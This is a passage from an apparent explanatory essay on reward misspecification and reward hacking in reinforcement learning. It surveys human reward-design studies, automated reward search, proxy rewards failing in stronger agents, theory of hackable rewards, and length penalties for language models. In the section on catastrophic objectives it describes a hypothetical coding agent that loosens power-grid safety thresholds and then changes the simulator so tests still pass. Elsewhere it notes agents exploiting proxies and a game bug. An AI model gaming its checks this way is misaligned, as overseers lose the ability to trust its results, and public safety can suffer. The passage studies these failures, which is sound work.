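Booth and colleagues then calculated the best policy under each submitted reward, using the participant's own discount factor, and compared its true score with that of the right policy. This test does not depend on luck in training. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the rewards passed, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners. Although the instructions had asked for a reward that works in all layouts, 53% of the participants had submitted one that made the wrong behaviour best in some of them.

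The most common source of trouble was that people chose the four numbers by ranking how good each situation was, which 83% of participants did in the transcripts. Only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. One of them, P23, remarked that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water. P23's final reward function, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], still made that mistake and failed in the opposite-corner layout.

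### Why P25's agent never leaves the water

Participant P25 reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, being both is worst, and avoiding thirst matters more than avoiding hunger. The resulting reward was [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0]. This looks reasonable as a ranking of single moments.

Suppose that food and water are nine steps apart, the longest distance on the 4 × 4 grid. An agent that keeps drinking is always hungry but never thirsty, and earns 0.3 per step. It could walk to the food instead. Even if it never becomes thirsty on the way, thirst returns on average ten steps after it starts eating, so it gets nine steps worth 1.0 and one worth −0.35. Then it has to walk back hungry and thirsty.

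| Part of the trip | Steps | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food | 9 | 2.70 |
| Eat until thirst returns | 10 | 8.65 |
| Walk back to the water | 9 | −9.00 |
| Drink | 1 | 0.30 |
| **Whole trip** | **29** | **2.65** |
| **Drinking for 29 steps instead** | **29** | **8.70** |

Without discounting, the agent earns more than three times as much reward by staying at the water, where its true score is zero, than by going for the food. The trip is actually even worse, because an agent that sets out for the food has a 61% chance of becoming thirsty before or as it arrives. If thirst could also return between drinks, the agent at the water would average 0.17 points per step, still nearly twice the 0.09 for the trip.

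Lowering the 0.3 to zero would not fix the reward, because the agent would then earn nothing at the water but lose 0.35 points on the trip. The penalty of −1 contributes just as much to the problem, because it applies on every step of the way back. Participant P5 noticed this problem and gave it as a reason for changing a reward.

Distance matters so much because a longer walk gives up more points for a meal that is worth the same. With food three steps away, a similar calculation that includes the trips cut short by thirst gives about 0.32 points per step for going to eat and 0.3 for staying. A designer who tested only the short layout could easily miss the problem.

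### Did the participants overfit their rewards?

Booth and colleagues call a reward overfitted if it beats some other reward in the settings the designer used but loses to it across a wider range of settings. To look for overfitting, they took the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. They trained agents on all of their rewards with DDQN, PPO and A2C, using standard settings. For 15 of the 22 (68%), a reward they had rejected clearly beat their final choice under at least one algorithm. P20, for example, gave up a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN for one that scored 1,031.

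The 68% is less reliable than the 53%. "Clearly" meant a lead of 20,000 points over 5,000 episodes, or four more steps without hunger per episode. Someone who tried four rewards had rejected three, and each of those had three chances, one per algorithm, to beat the final choice. Each result was also an average of only ten noisy runs. When Booth and colleagues compared averages over the three algorithms instead, the share fell to 46% (11 of 24).

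They also discarded the algorithm and settings each participant had chosen. A rejected reward that does better with DDQN may also have been better in the participant's own setting, in which case the participant chose badly. Besides, the participants' job was to train one good agent, so a reward that suits only one algorithm is good enough.

It becomes a problem when somebody reuses the reward, as most people in the survey had done. Booth and colleagues recommend keeping two rewards, a fixed one that defines the task and a tuned one that helps a particular algorithm learn.

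### Larger tasks and more experienced designers

The results so far come from one toy task, and 29 of the 30 participants were students, seven of them undergraduates. The first 12 participants had a harder 6 × 6 grid, and only four of them submitted a reward that worked in every layout, compared with 10 of the 18 on the smaller grid. A professional would have more than an hour, but a real task has more than four weights, and its true score rarely appears on a graph during training.

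Two later studies suggest that the difficulty is not limited to students with an hour for the task. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, showed 11 practitioners pairs of reward functions, taken from the 2023 experiment or rescaled from it, and asked which would train the better agent. The practitioners chose correctly 65% of the time, and just over half of them did no better than guessing. One found it "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen".

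The same people were right 93% of the time when they also saw an alignment score. This score is Kendall's tau again, but it compares a person's ranking of example runs with the ranking by return. Suppose a car's return is 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who crashes one time in ten averages 4, so the reward ranks that driver above the parked car, while most people would rank the parked car higher. These four cases form six pairs, and the other five are in the right order, so the alignment score is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. In the experiment, the ranking of example runs came from the true score. A real expert would have to rank the runs by hand and could make mistakes.

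In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) used a larger task and participants who all had a master's degree or a doctorate. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft must land on a pad between two flags, and the reward is a sum of eight weighted terms. Eleven practitioners tuned the weights to match an expert's preferences between pairs of landings. Five saw only the returns of each landing, and agents trained on their final rewards reached the pad in 20% of attempts. For the six who also saw the alignment score, the figure was 63%.

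The groups are so small that the size of the gap is very uncertain. The first group changed their weights 50 times on average and the second 44 times, so a lack of effort doesn't explain either result.

### Programs that write rewards

If people are bad at this, a program that tries hundreds of rewards might do better. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early attempt. It gives the language model GPT-4 a task description and the simulator's source code, and has it write 16 reward functions. Eureka trains an agent on each, picks the reward whose agent gets the best true score, and shows GPT-4 how each term of that reward changed during training. GPT-4 then writes 16 revised versions. Five independent runs of five rounds each produce 400 rewards per task.

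Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. Eureka's rewards are often still weighted sums. One adds 0.5 times a rotation term and 0.3 times a distance term, and subtracts 0.2 times a penalty for spinning.

Eureka would catch P25's mistake, because an agent that stays at the water gets a true score of zero and the search discards the reward function that trained it. The search does not guard against overfitting to one training setup, since it trains every candidate for a task with PPO and the same settings. Ma and colleagues cite Booth and colleagues on this problem and respond by giving GPT-4 more detail about how the algorithm handles each term, which fits the reward function more closely to that algorithm. This is fine for a designer who keeps the algorithm, but one who changes it should probably run the search again.

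Automated searches can also abandon a good reward, as P20 did. *R^2E* (2026) points out that Eureka bases each revision on the latest round, even if that round was worse than the one before. The paper's system keeps a permanent pool of the best rewards and outperformed the methods it was compared with on 14 tasks.

Eureka also needs a person to supply the true score. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) instead used language models to derive the measures of success from a written description. The results were about as good as Eureka's or better, but the average candidate failed, so finding a good one took several runs. The definition of success now comes from a language model instead of a person, and an error in it would affect every reward that follows.

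A supplied score can also leave things out. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) asked for a humanoid robot that walks up to a package and pushes it to a target. With Eureka's reward, the robot got the package there but kicked or threw it. Their system adds a model that checks videos of the robot and identifies which parts of the instruction it did not follow. The robot then pushed the package as asked, although the success rate on some other tasks was lower than Eureka's. A similar model also judged how well the robots had followed instructions, so people still need to confirm the improvement.

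*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), published this month, is the broadest comparison of these methods so far. It tests six of them with equal training budgets and finds that most perform about equally well. Extra rounds help less and less, probably because most of the rewards are weighted sums and later rounds mainly adjust the weights. Of 30 design choices, some from earlier papers and some new, only four clearly helped across tasks. Researchers' intuitions about automating reward design thus seem to transfer poorly between settings, much like the rewards in Hungry-Thirsty.

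Two of the researchers also watched videos of the trained robots. In the walking and crawling tasks, nine of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the two raters judged all nine unnatural. Their judgment is weak evidence, because naturalness is a matter of taste and both knew the project. It was supported by a simple check, in which hand-written policies that hop backwards or rock in place earned about as much reward.

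In another task, a robot scratches an itch on a patient's arm. One policy scored well on the benchmark's reward, yet it once pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg. It did poorly on a separate measure of human preferences, but a search that ranks candidates by the benchmark's reward alone would have kept it.

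## What happens when stronger agents optimise wrongly weighted rewards

An agent can get better at earning its reward while getting worse at its task. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested whether this happens more with stronger agents. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulators, trained weaker and stronger agents on them, and scored each agent on a true reward it had not trained on.

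### Nine flawed rewards in four simulators

In the traffic simulator, the agent controls the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers, and should keep commutes short and acceleration low. The pandemic simulator uses data from Austin, Texas. Each day the agent tightens, relaxes or keeps the COVID restrictions, balancing health, the economy and political cost. In the glucose simulator, the agent gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes and gets a new glucose reading every five minutes. In the last simulator, the Atari game Riverraid, the agent flies a plane over a river and shoots enemies.

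Some of the proxies are misweighted, meaning they include the right terms in the wrong proportions. Others use the wrong measure, such as average traffic speed instead of average commute time. One has the wrong scope because it measures speed only near the point where cars merge. Similarly, a city that monitored only its highways might push congestion onto local streets.

The table shows whether the true reward fell as the agents became stronger, and whether it fell abruptly.

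| Simulator | Flaw in the proxy | Kind of error | True reward fell | Abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards speed instead of short commutes | Wrong measure | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Wrong scope | Yes | Yes |
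| Pandemic | Penalises harm to health too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Pandemic | Ignores political cost | Wrong measure | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Includes a penalty for shooting | Wrong measure | No | No |
| Glucose | Scores health risk instead of cost | Wrong measure | Yes | No |

### What the stronger agents did

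Pan and colleagues measured an agent's strength mainly by the size of its neural network, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulator. Larger networks generally earned more proxy reward, but with five of the nine proxies they earned less true reward. In four of those five cases, the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour once its network passed a certain size.

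Small networks rewarded for average speed learned to merge their cars onto the highway, which slightly slowed the cars already there. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. This raised average speed because the many cars on the highway could drive faster, but it also raised average commute time because the stopped cars were stuck. A designer who had tested only small networks would not have seen this problem.

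In the pandemic simulator, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but the proxy reward did not include how the public might react to restrictions when few people were visibly ill.

The glucose result depends on whose objective counts as the true one. Larger networks reduced the patient's health risk by giving more insulin, but the true reward was the total cost of treatment, and the extra insulin cost more than it saved. At the prices used, $0.32 for a unit of insulin and $1,350 for an emergency visit, 100 extra units cover their cost only if they lower the chance of a visit by at least 2.4 percentage points. A patient who could easily afford insulin might still prefer the larger networks' treatment.

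Stronger agents scored higher on the true reward, the game score, when the Riverraid proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks steered better and survived longer, so they passed more checkpoints and earned more points. However, some agents exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level.

Pan and colleagues also varied three other kinds of strength, each in one simulator. Finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward in the traffic simulator, and more COVID testing lowered it slightly in the pandemic simulator. The proxy reward stayed about the same in both cases, so it is doubtful that these agents optimised it any better. Longer training, tested with a misweighted reward, had a clearer effect.

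### A misweighted reward in Riverraid

In the training-time experiment, the true reward was for staying alive as long as possible while moving smoothly. The proxy had the same two terms but penalised jerky movement too little. Both rewards rose early in training, but then the true reward fell while the proxy reward kept rising.

Suppose each frame of survival is worth 1 point and each jerk should subtract 0.5, but the designer sets the penalty at 0.1.

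| Agent | Frames survived | Jerks | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 300 | 150 | 285 | 225 |
| Competent | 1,000 | 400 | 960 | 800 |
| Expert | 1,100 | 800 | 1,020 | 700 |

A beginner can improve its survival so much that the penalty for jerks hardly matters, but a competent agent has fewer easy improvements left. To survive another 100 frames, it has to make 400 more jerks, which subtract 40 points under the proxy and 200 under the true reward. The proxy's weights were wrong from the start, but the error had no effect until the agent was good enough that surviving longer required many more jerks.

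### Whether misweighting is the safer mistake

In the table, the true reward fell for one of the four misweighted proxies and four of the other five. With so few cases, chance alone would produce a split at least this favourable to misweighting about one time in six. The table is therefore only weak evidence that designers are safer if they measure the right things but are unsure of the weights.

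The count also depends on how one classifies the cases. The table lists the misweighted Riverraid proxy as harmless, although longer training on it lowered the true reward. It lists ignoring political cost as a wrong measure, but this is the same as giving that term a weight of zero. It also lists only one misweighted traffic proxy as harmful. But one of the researchers labelled a collection of trained policies as acceptable or problematic to test ways of detecting bad policies. Among the policies trained on misweighted traffic rewards, 7 of the 10 on one road network and 9 of the 12 on another were problematic.

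Pan and colleagues built each flaw by hand, so the misweighted proxies may have been less wrong than the other proxies. Their results are therefore weak evidence that wrong weights do less harm than other errors, but good evidence that wrong weights can do harm that appears only in stronger agents.

In most cases, the harmful proxy rewards had a clear positive correlation with the true rewards across 30 test runs, even for agents whose true reward had fallen. A designer therefore can't rule out this problem by checking that the two usually rise together.

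### Why further optimisation starts to do harm

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this rise and fall with geometry. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point in a space with many dimensions. The points for all possible policies form a convex region, which means that a straight line between any two of them stays inside. The region's corners are policies that never choose at random.

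The reward weights define a direction across this region. A policy's return depends only on how far its point lies in that direction, so the best policy is the one whose point lies farthest. At least one corner of the region is always among the best points. Changing the weights turns the direction and may make a different corner the farthest.

We can draw a simplified version in two dimensions, win probability and speed score, using the careful, brisk and rushed policies from the earlier invented example. Suppose the true weights are 0.8 for winning and 0.2 for speed, but the designer sets the speed weight to 0.6. This error turns the reward direction by about 23 degrees. Training starts from a poor policy and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest.

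| Point on the path | Win probability | Speed score | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Edge of the region | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| End (rushed) | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| Best true policy (brisk), not on the path | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

Inside the region, the agent can win more and play faster at the same time, so both the proxy and true returns rise. At the edge, which runs from brisk to rushed, it has to give up 0.625 points of win probability for each point of speed. The agent accepts this trade because a point of speed is worth 0.75 points of win probability under the proxy, but it is worth only 0.25 under the true weights. The last 0.03 gain in proxy return therefore comes with a 0.10 drop in true return.

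Wrong weights do harm only where the task offers a trade that raises the reward under one set of weights and lowers it under the other. Moving from careful to brisk play loses 0.17 points of win probability for each point of speed gained. That trade raises the reward under both sets of weights, so the error makes no difference there. This may be why some of Pan and colleagues' misweighted proxies were harmless.

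The geometry may also explain the abrupt changes. A small network can carry out only some policies. A larger one may reach a new corner, and if that corner is the farthest in the proxy's direction, the best policy jumps to it. Karwowski and colleagues did not vary network size, so this link between the two papers is an inference.

One study measured how often the true reward rises and then falls as optimisation pressure on a proxy increases. It used small artificial tasks, including grids, trees and randomly generated environments. It drew pairs of random rewards, treated one in each pair as the true reward, and blended it with the other in different proportions to make ten proxies. It then trained policies on each proxy, increasing the optimisation pressure by allowing them to depart further from random behaviour.

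The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. Falls were less common when the proxy was close to the true reward, and less severe when the agent discounted the future heavily. The rewards were picked at random, which no designer does, so the figure does not estimate how often hand-written rewards fail. It also gives small and large falls equal weight.

### Stopping before the fall

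If the true return rises before it falls, a designer could stop training in between. The difficulty is that nobody can see the true return during training. Karwowski and colleagues' solution requires only a limit on how wrong the proxy could be, expressed as the largest plausible angle θ between the proxy and the true reward. Training should stop before the first step for which

gain in proxy return / distance moved < sin(θ) × length of the proxy's direction

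When the proxy return rises by less than sin(θ) times the length of the proxy's direction per unit of distance, further training would lower the return for at least one reward within the angle θ of the proxy. In the example, the length is 1 and θ is 23°, so this threshold is about 0.39. The proxy return rises by 1 per unit of distance on the way to the edge but by only 0.08 along it, so training stops at the edge with a true return of 0.68, close to the best possible 0.70.

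The rule guards against the worst case, so it can lose return when the true weights are not the worst case. Suppose the designer had set the speed weight too low instead of too high, with a true weight of 1.37 and the same 23-degree error. The rushed policy would then be best, and stopping at the edge would give up 17% of the achievable return.

In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall, but the average loss of reward ranged from 10% to 44%, depending on the type and size of the task. The losses were smaller when θ was small. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

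The guarantee also fails if the designer is overconfident and sets θ too small. The agent can then do as badly as one trained without the rule. The formula also uses the distance between action frequencies, which are hard to estimate in a large task.

### When two sets of weights can never disagree

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) proves that it is almost never possible to find a proxy that is safe to optimise without limit. Two rewards are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and increasing the return under one never decreases the return under the other.

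"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" calls two rewards unhackable if no change of policy raises the expected return on one while lowering it on the other. Its main theorem covers the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random. If two rewards are unhackable on this set, either they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. A useful proxy is therefore completely safe only if it is equivalent to the true reward. This is still true if we consider only policies that come close to the best proxy return.

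With the weights above, moving from any policy inside the region to a nearby one that scores 0.10 higher on speed but has a 0.05 lower win probability raises the proxy return by 0.02 and lowers the true return by 0.02. The two returns also move in opposite directions for any other trade that gives up between 0.25 and 0.75 points of win probability per point of speed, which are the exchange rates set by the two sets of weights. A region that extends in both directions always contains such trades.

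Different weights can produce the same ranking of policies if the terms change in proportion to each other. If a machine burns the same amount of fuel on every step, for example, a designer can move weight between time and fuel without changing the ranking.

The result is less bleak if the agent has only a limited number of policies. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true values of the rooms are 1, 1.5 and 2, but the proxy gives 1 point for each. These wrong weights are safe because no combination with more rooms has a lower true value than one with fewer. If the kitchen is really worth 3, the proxy becomes hackable. It gives 2 points for cleaning the attic and bedroom and only 1 for cleaning the kitchen, although the kitchen is worth more (3 compared with 2.5).

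Even the safe version is safe only if the robot doesn't act at random. Suppose it can clean the attic every day and also clean the bedroom on a random one day in ten. Its average proxy return is then 1.1, higher than the 1 it would get for cleaning only the kitchen, but its average true return is 1.15, lower than the 2 it would get for the kitchen.

Skalse and colleagues also claimed that for any finite set of at least two different policies, every reward has a safe proxy that is neither useless nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by adding the condition that the policies must not all lie on one line in the space of action frequencies. The original claim fails with just two policies because a second reward either ties them, which makes it useless, ranks them in the same order, which makes it equivalent, or reverses them, which makes it unsafe.

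### How large the harm can be

A designer cannot learn from the theorem whether training will find a harmful policy or how bad that policy would be. Two rewards count as hackable even if they disagree only about policies whose returns differ by a millionth of a point, or about a policy with a low proxy return and a high true one, which training is unlikely to reach. For these reasons, Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict, and they stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked.

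When the only error is in the weights, the harm is limited. In the example, the proxy return equals the true return plus 0.4 times the speed score. The rushed policy has the highest proxy return, so its larger speed term must at least offset any true return it loses compared with brisk play. Its speed score is 0.4 higher than brisk play's, so the loss can be at most 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The actual loss is 0.12.

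If an agent finds the best policy for the proxy, the true reward it loses compared with the best policy for the true reward has an upper bound. The bound is the error in each weight times the difference in that term between the two policies, summed over all terms. If every term runs from 0 to 1 and the weight errors add up to 0.1, the loss is at most 0.1, however strong the agent is. This is a good reason to limit the range of each term. If a term can grow forever, like the points in the boat race, even a small error in its weight can do unlimited harm. The bound on the loss does not cover aims the designer left out of the true reward.

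### Staying close to a policy that works

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking in a way that takes the amount of harm into account. The proxy must correlate positively with the true reward in the situations encountered by a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy gives a lower true return than the base policy did. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. By this standard, a small disagreement between two sets of weights is harmless as long as the agent still improves on the base policy.

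They also prove a lower limit on how much the true return improves:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Here r is the correlation, and χ² (chi-squared) measures how much the new policy differs from the base policy in the situations it reaches and the actions it takes there. The formula measures each gain in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. For example, with r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.375.

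This guarantee has much the same form as Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule. If we treat the correlation r as the cosine of an angle, √(1 − r²) is the sine of that angle. In both cases, a change is safe only if the proxy gain per unit of distance exceeds the sine of the possible angular error.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in three of Pan and colleagues' simulators by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the base policy. The table shows the true return, and values closer to zero are better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands, and each penalty row gives the best result from several versions of the penalty.

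| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, with a penalty for unusual actions | −1.29 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Proxy, with a penalty for unusual situations | −1.15 | −10.24 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Optimising the proxy alone was disastrous in all three environments. Penalising unusual actions prevented the collapse in each, but clearly improved on the base policy only in traffic. In the glucose simulator, giving slightly less insulin at each step looks like a small change in actions, but over time it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalising unusual situations prevents this.

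In the glucose simulator, health is the true reward and the proxy overemphasises saving money, the reverse of their roles in Pan and colleagues' version. Optimising either measure at the expense of the other did harm, so neither is a safe stand-in for the other.

The same weakness probably affected Pan and colleagues' attempt to detect bad policies. Their detectors compared an agent's actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. On the two misweighted traffic rewards, the better detectors gave a problematic policy a higher warning score than an acceptable one 81% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But every detector scored below 60% on at least one of the five tasks.

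Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee requires the designer to know the correlation, or at least a lower limit on it, even though the designer can't measure the true reward everywhere. It also requires a base policy that is already fairly good. If the base policy spends one step in 10,000 in some useful situation and the new policy spends half its time there, χ² is about 2,500. With a correlation of 0.8, the proxy would then have to rise by 30 standard deviations before the formula guaranteed any improvement in the true reward. The guarantee would be useless for an agent like OpenAI Five, which began with random play that almost never won.

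The experiments were also more favourable than real use would be, because the table reports the best penalty strength for each method, and choosing that strength requires the true reward. Situation-based penalties did, however, work over a wider range of strengths than action-based ones.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* criticises the method for still optimising a single fixed proxy. It proposes training the agent for the worst reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. If the designer knows that the reward is a weighted sum of certain terms, this approach can use that knowledge to produce better policies and show which weights would be worst. It therefore suits misweighting well, because the terms are right and only the weights are in doubt.

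### Whether enough strength always leads to catastrophe

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make the much stronger claim that a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed reward for outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information. They call a result catastrophic if it is clearly worse than what the designer could expect from a policy that knew nothing about the task. For example, a very capable robot with the wrong goal might rearrange the world to reach that goal, which could be much worse than an untrained robot falling over.

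One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and whether the software passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. This increases its reward but also the risk of a serious blackout.

Their theorem gives a minimum for the information that the proxy must contain about the true reward:

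bits needed ≥ (1/p) × D

Here p is the chance that a capable agent can bring about the most achievable outcome, and D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. If the safety threshold is 0.5 on a scale where pursuing an arbitrary goal scores about 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is also one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or roughly 290 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues have far larger numbers in mind, with perhaps terabytes to specify one outcome and millions or billions of outcomes to specify. Whether the requirement is impractical therefore depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

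The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so that knowing how good one is reveals nothing about the others. This is false in a case of pure misweighting, because the right weights for winning, time and missiles determine the value of every outcome. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a composite reward contains too little information, even though three weights stored as 32-bit numbers contain at most 96 bits. A second version of the theorem allows outcomes to share a value within groups, but it still assumes that the groups are independent.

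The argument is more relevant to whatever the designer left out of the formula, such as the safety thresholds in the power grid. It also assumes that the designer sets the reward in advance and never corrects it, and that the agent knows its environment and finds the best possible policy. Marklund and colleagues suggest relaxing the first assumption by letting the agent keep learning what people want. OpenAI Five's developers took a simpler approach. They monitored the win rate and went back if it fell.

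Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call "Goldilocks' Law". However little information the designer provides, some combination of proxy and limit on the agent's optimisation does better than an uninformed policy, as long as some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. The result guarantees that a good limit exists but does not identify it.

In driving, more training has helped even though the penalty for crashing was far too low. The best simulated cars of 2025 could probably avoid most crashes without giving up much progress, so the low penalty seldom mattered.

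## Language models: rewarding correct answers, short reasoning and few tool calls

Many developers train language models with a reward much like the one for simulated aircraft. The model is the agent, and an episode is usually one answer to one question. The outcome term scores whether the answer is correct. A reasoning model works through a problem in text before answering, and the time term depends on the length of that text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Every token takes time and computing power to produce. The resource term counts tool calls, such as web searches or runs of a program the model wrote.

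Models trained without rewards for short reasoning or few tool calls can be very wasteful. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (Arora and Zanette, 2025) reports that a reasoning model wrote more than a page before answering what 1 + 1 is. In *Acting Less is Reasoning More!* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a model rewarded only for correct answers ran 3.3 searches per question, while a version also rewarded for making few tool calls ran 1.0 and was almost as accurate. Such rewards can greatly reduce reasoning length and tool use, but the results depend heavily on how the designer combines them with the reward for correctness.

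### A length penalty at four weights

Arora and Zanette's reward applies the length penalty only to correct answers:

reward = correct × (1 − α · σ(z))

z = (length − average length) / standard deviation of length

Here "correct" is 1 or 0, and α, which must be below 1, is the weight on length. The average and standard deviation come from the model's correct answers to the same question, so a question that needs long reasoning doesn't lead to a larger penalty. The sigmoid function σ turns z into a number between 0 and 1, which is 0.5 for an answer of average length. A wrong answer earns 0, so even a very long correct answer earns more than a wrong one.

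The table shows the reward for a correct answer at each weight tested. The fifth column gives the share of its correct answers that a model could lose without lowering its overall reward, if it wrote answers one standard deviation shorter than average. The last column compares results for a model with 7 billion parameters (learned numbers) before and after this training.

| α | One standard deviation shorter | Average length | One standard deviation longer | Correct answers it could lose | Reported result |
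|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.987 | 0.975 | 0.963 | 1.2% | |
| 0.1 | 0.973 | 0.950 | 0.927 | 2.4% | MATH: 4,000 to 2,800 tokens, accuracy down 1% |
| 0.2 | 0.946 | 0.900 | 0.854 | 4.9% | AIME: 14,000 to 9,000 tokens, accuracy down 2% |
| 0.4 | 0.892 | 0.800 | 0.708 | 10.4% | Larger drop in accuracy than at the other weights |

MATH is a standard set of mathematics problems, and AIME is a much harder competition with 30 problems. Arora and Zanette ran each AIME problem ten times, so a 2% drop means about six more failures in 300 attempts and could easily be due to chance.

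Answers to both sets also became shorter when α was zero, so the penalty accounts for only part of the saving. The model trained at α = 0.2 used 22% fewer tokens on AIME than the one trained at α = 0, and 77% fewer on GSM8K, a set of primary-school problems. The best argument for the penalty is therefore that it mostly removed reasoning where the model needed it least.

Trading accuracy for fewer tokens is worthwhile if a mistake does little harm. At α = 0.1, the model uses about 120,000 fewer tokens on 100 MATH questions and gets about one more of them wrong. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, this saves about $1.20 per additional mistake, which is far too little if a mistake costs hundreds of dollars.

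Arora and Zanette prove that the best possible policy under their reward is always correct. The proof assumes that the model can learn any policy and that it can find a correct answer to every question. A real model fails on some questions, so it can gain reward by giving up a little accuracy for brevity. It can make this trade repeatedly, because the penalty compares each answer with the model's current average length. As that average falls, the model has to write even less to earn the same bonus. Their training lasted only 100 steps, which is too short to show how far this would go.

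The designer also can't tell from the weight how long the answers will be. *L1* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025) instead puts the desired length in the prompt and rewards the model for accuracy and for keeping to that length. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) uses the same rewards, with limits from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

### How GRPO cancels the weight on length

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a widely used method for training these models. For each question, the model writes a group of answers. GRPO turns the reward for each answer into an advantage, which determines how strongly training makes that answer more likely (if positive) or less likely (if negative):

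advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The division can cancel the weight on length. Suppose a group has four correct answers, and the reward is 1 minus a penalty for every 1,000 tokens.

| Length in tokens | Reward with a penalty of 0.1 | Reward with a penalty of 0.001 | Advantage in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.999 | 1.34 |
| 2,000 | 0.8 | 0.998 | 0.45 |
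| 3,000 | 0.7 | 0.997 | −0.45 |
| 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.996 | −1.34 |

A weight 100 times as large makes the differences between the rewards 100 times as large, but it does the same to the standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same. With a weight of exactly zero, all four rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the group. A designer who changes the weight from 0 to 0.001 therefore goes from no pressure on length to full pressure. (Programs usually add a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so in practice a weight about as small as that number would have a weaker effect.)

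The weight still matters if the group contains both correct and wrong answers. If the 1,000-token answer is wrong and the other three are correct, a penalty of 0.1 gives the 2,000-token answer an advantage of 0.85 and the 4,000-token answer 0.28. A penalty of 0.01 gives them 0.60 and 0.55, so length makes little difference.

A small weight therefore protects accuracy only on questions that the model sometimes gets wrong. In a group of eight answers, a model that is right half the time almost never gets all eight right. A model that is right 90% of the time gets all eight right in 43% of groups, and at 99% accuracy this rises to 92%. As the model improves, the length penalty affects its training more and more, even though the designer hasn't changed the weight.

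Arora and Zanette found the same problem in their own reward. If all the answers are correct and their rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1, the shortest answer has an advantage of √3, or about 1.73, for any α. When they trained a model with this division, its answers quickly became shorter and its accuracy dropped sharply. Their main method omits the division and subtracts the average reward of the other answers in the group. In the example above, this would give the shortest answer an advantage of 0.2 with the larger penalty and 0.002 with the smaller one.

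### What to do about wrong answers

The cancellation does more damage when every answer is wrong. If the length penalty also applied to wrong answers, the four rewards in the table would each be 1 point lower, but the advantages would stay the same. Training would then push the model towards the shortest wrong answer as strongly as towards the shortest correct one. The model would learn to give short wrong answers to the questions that are hardest for it, where more reasoning might have helped.

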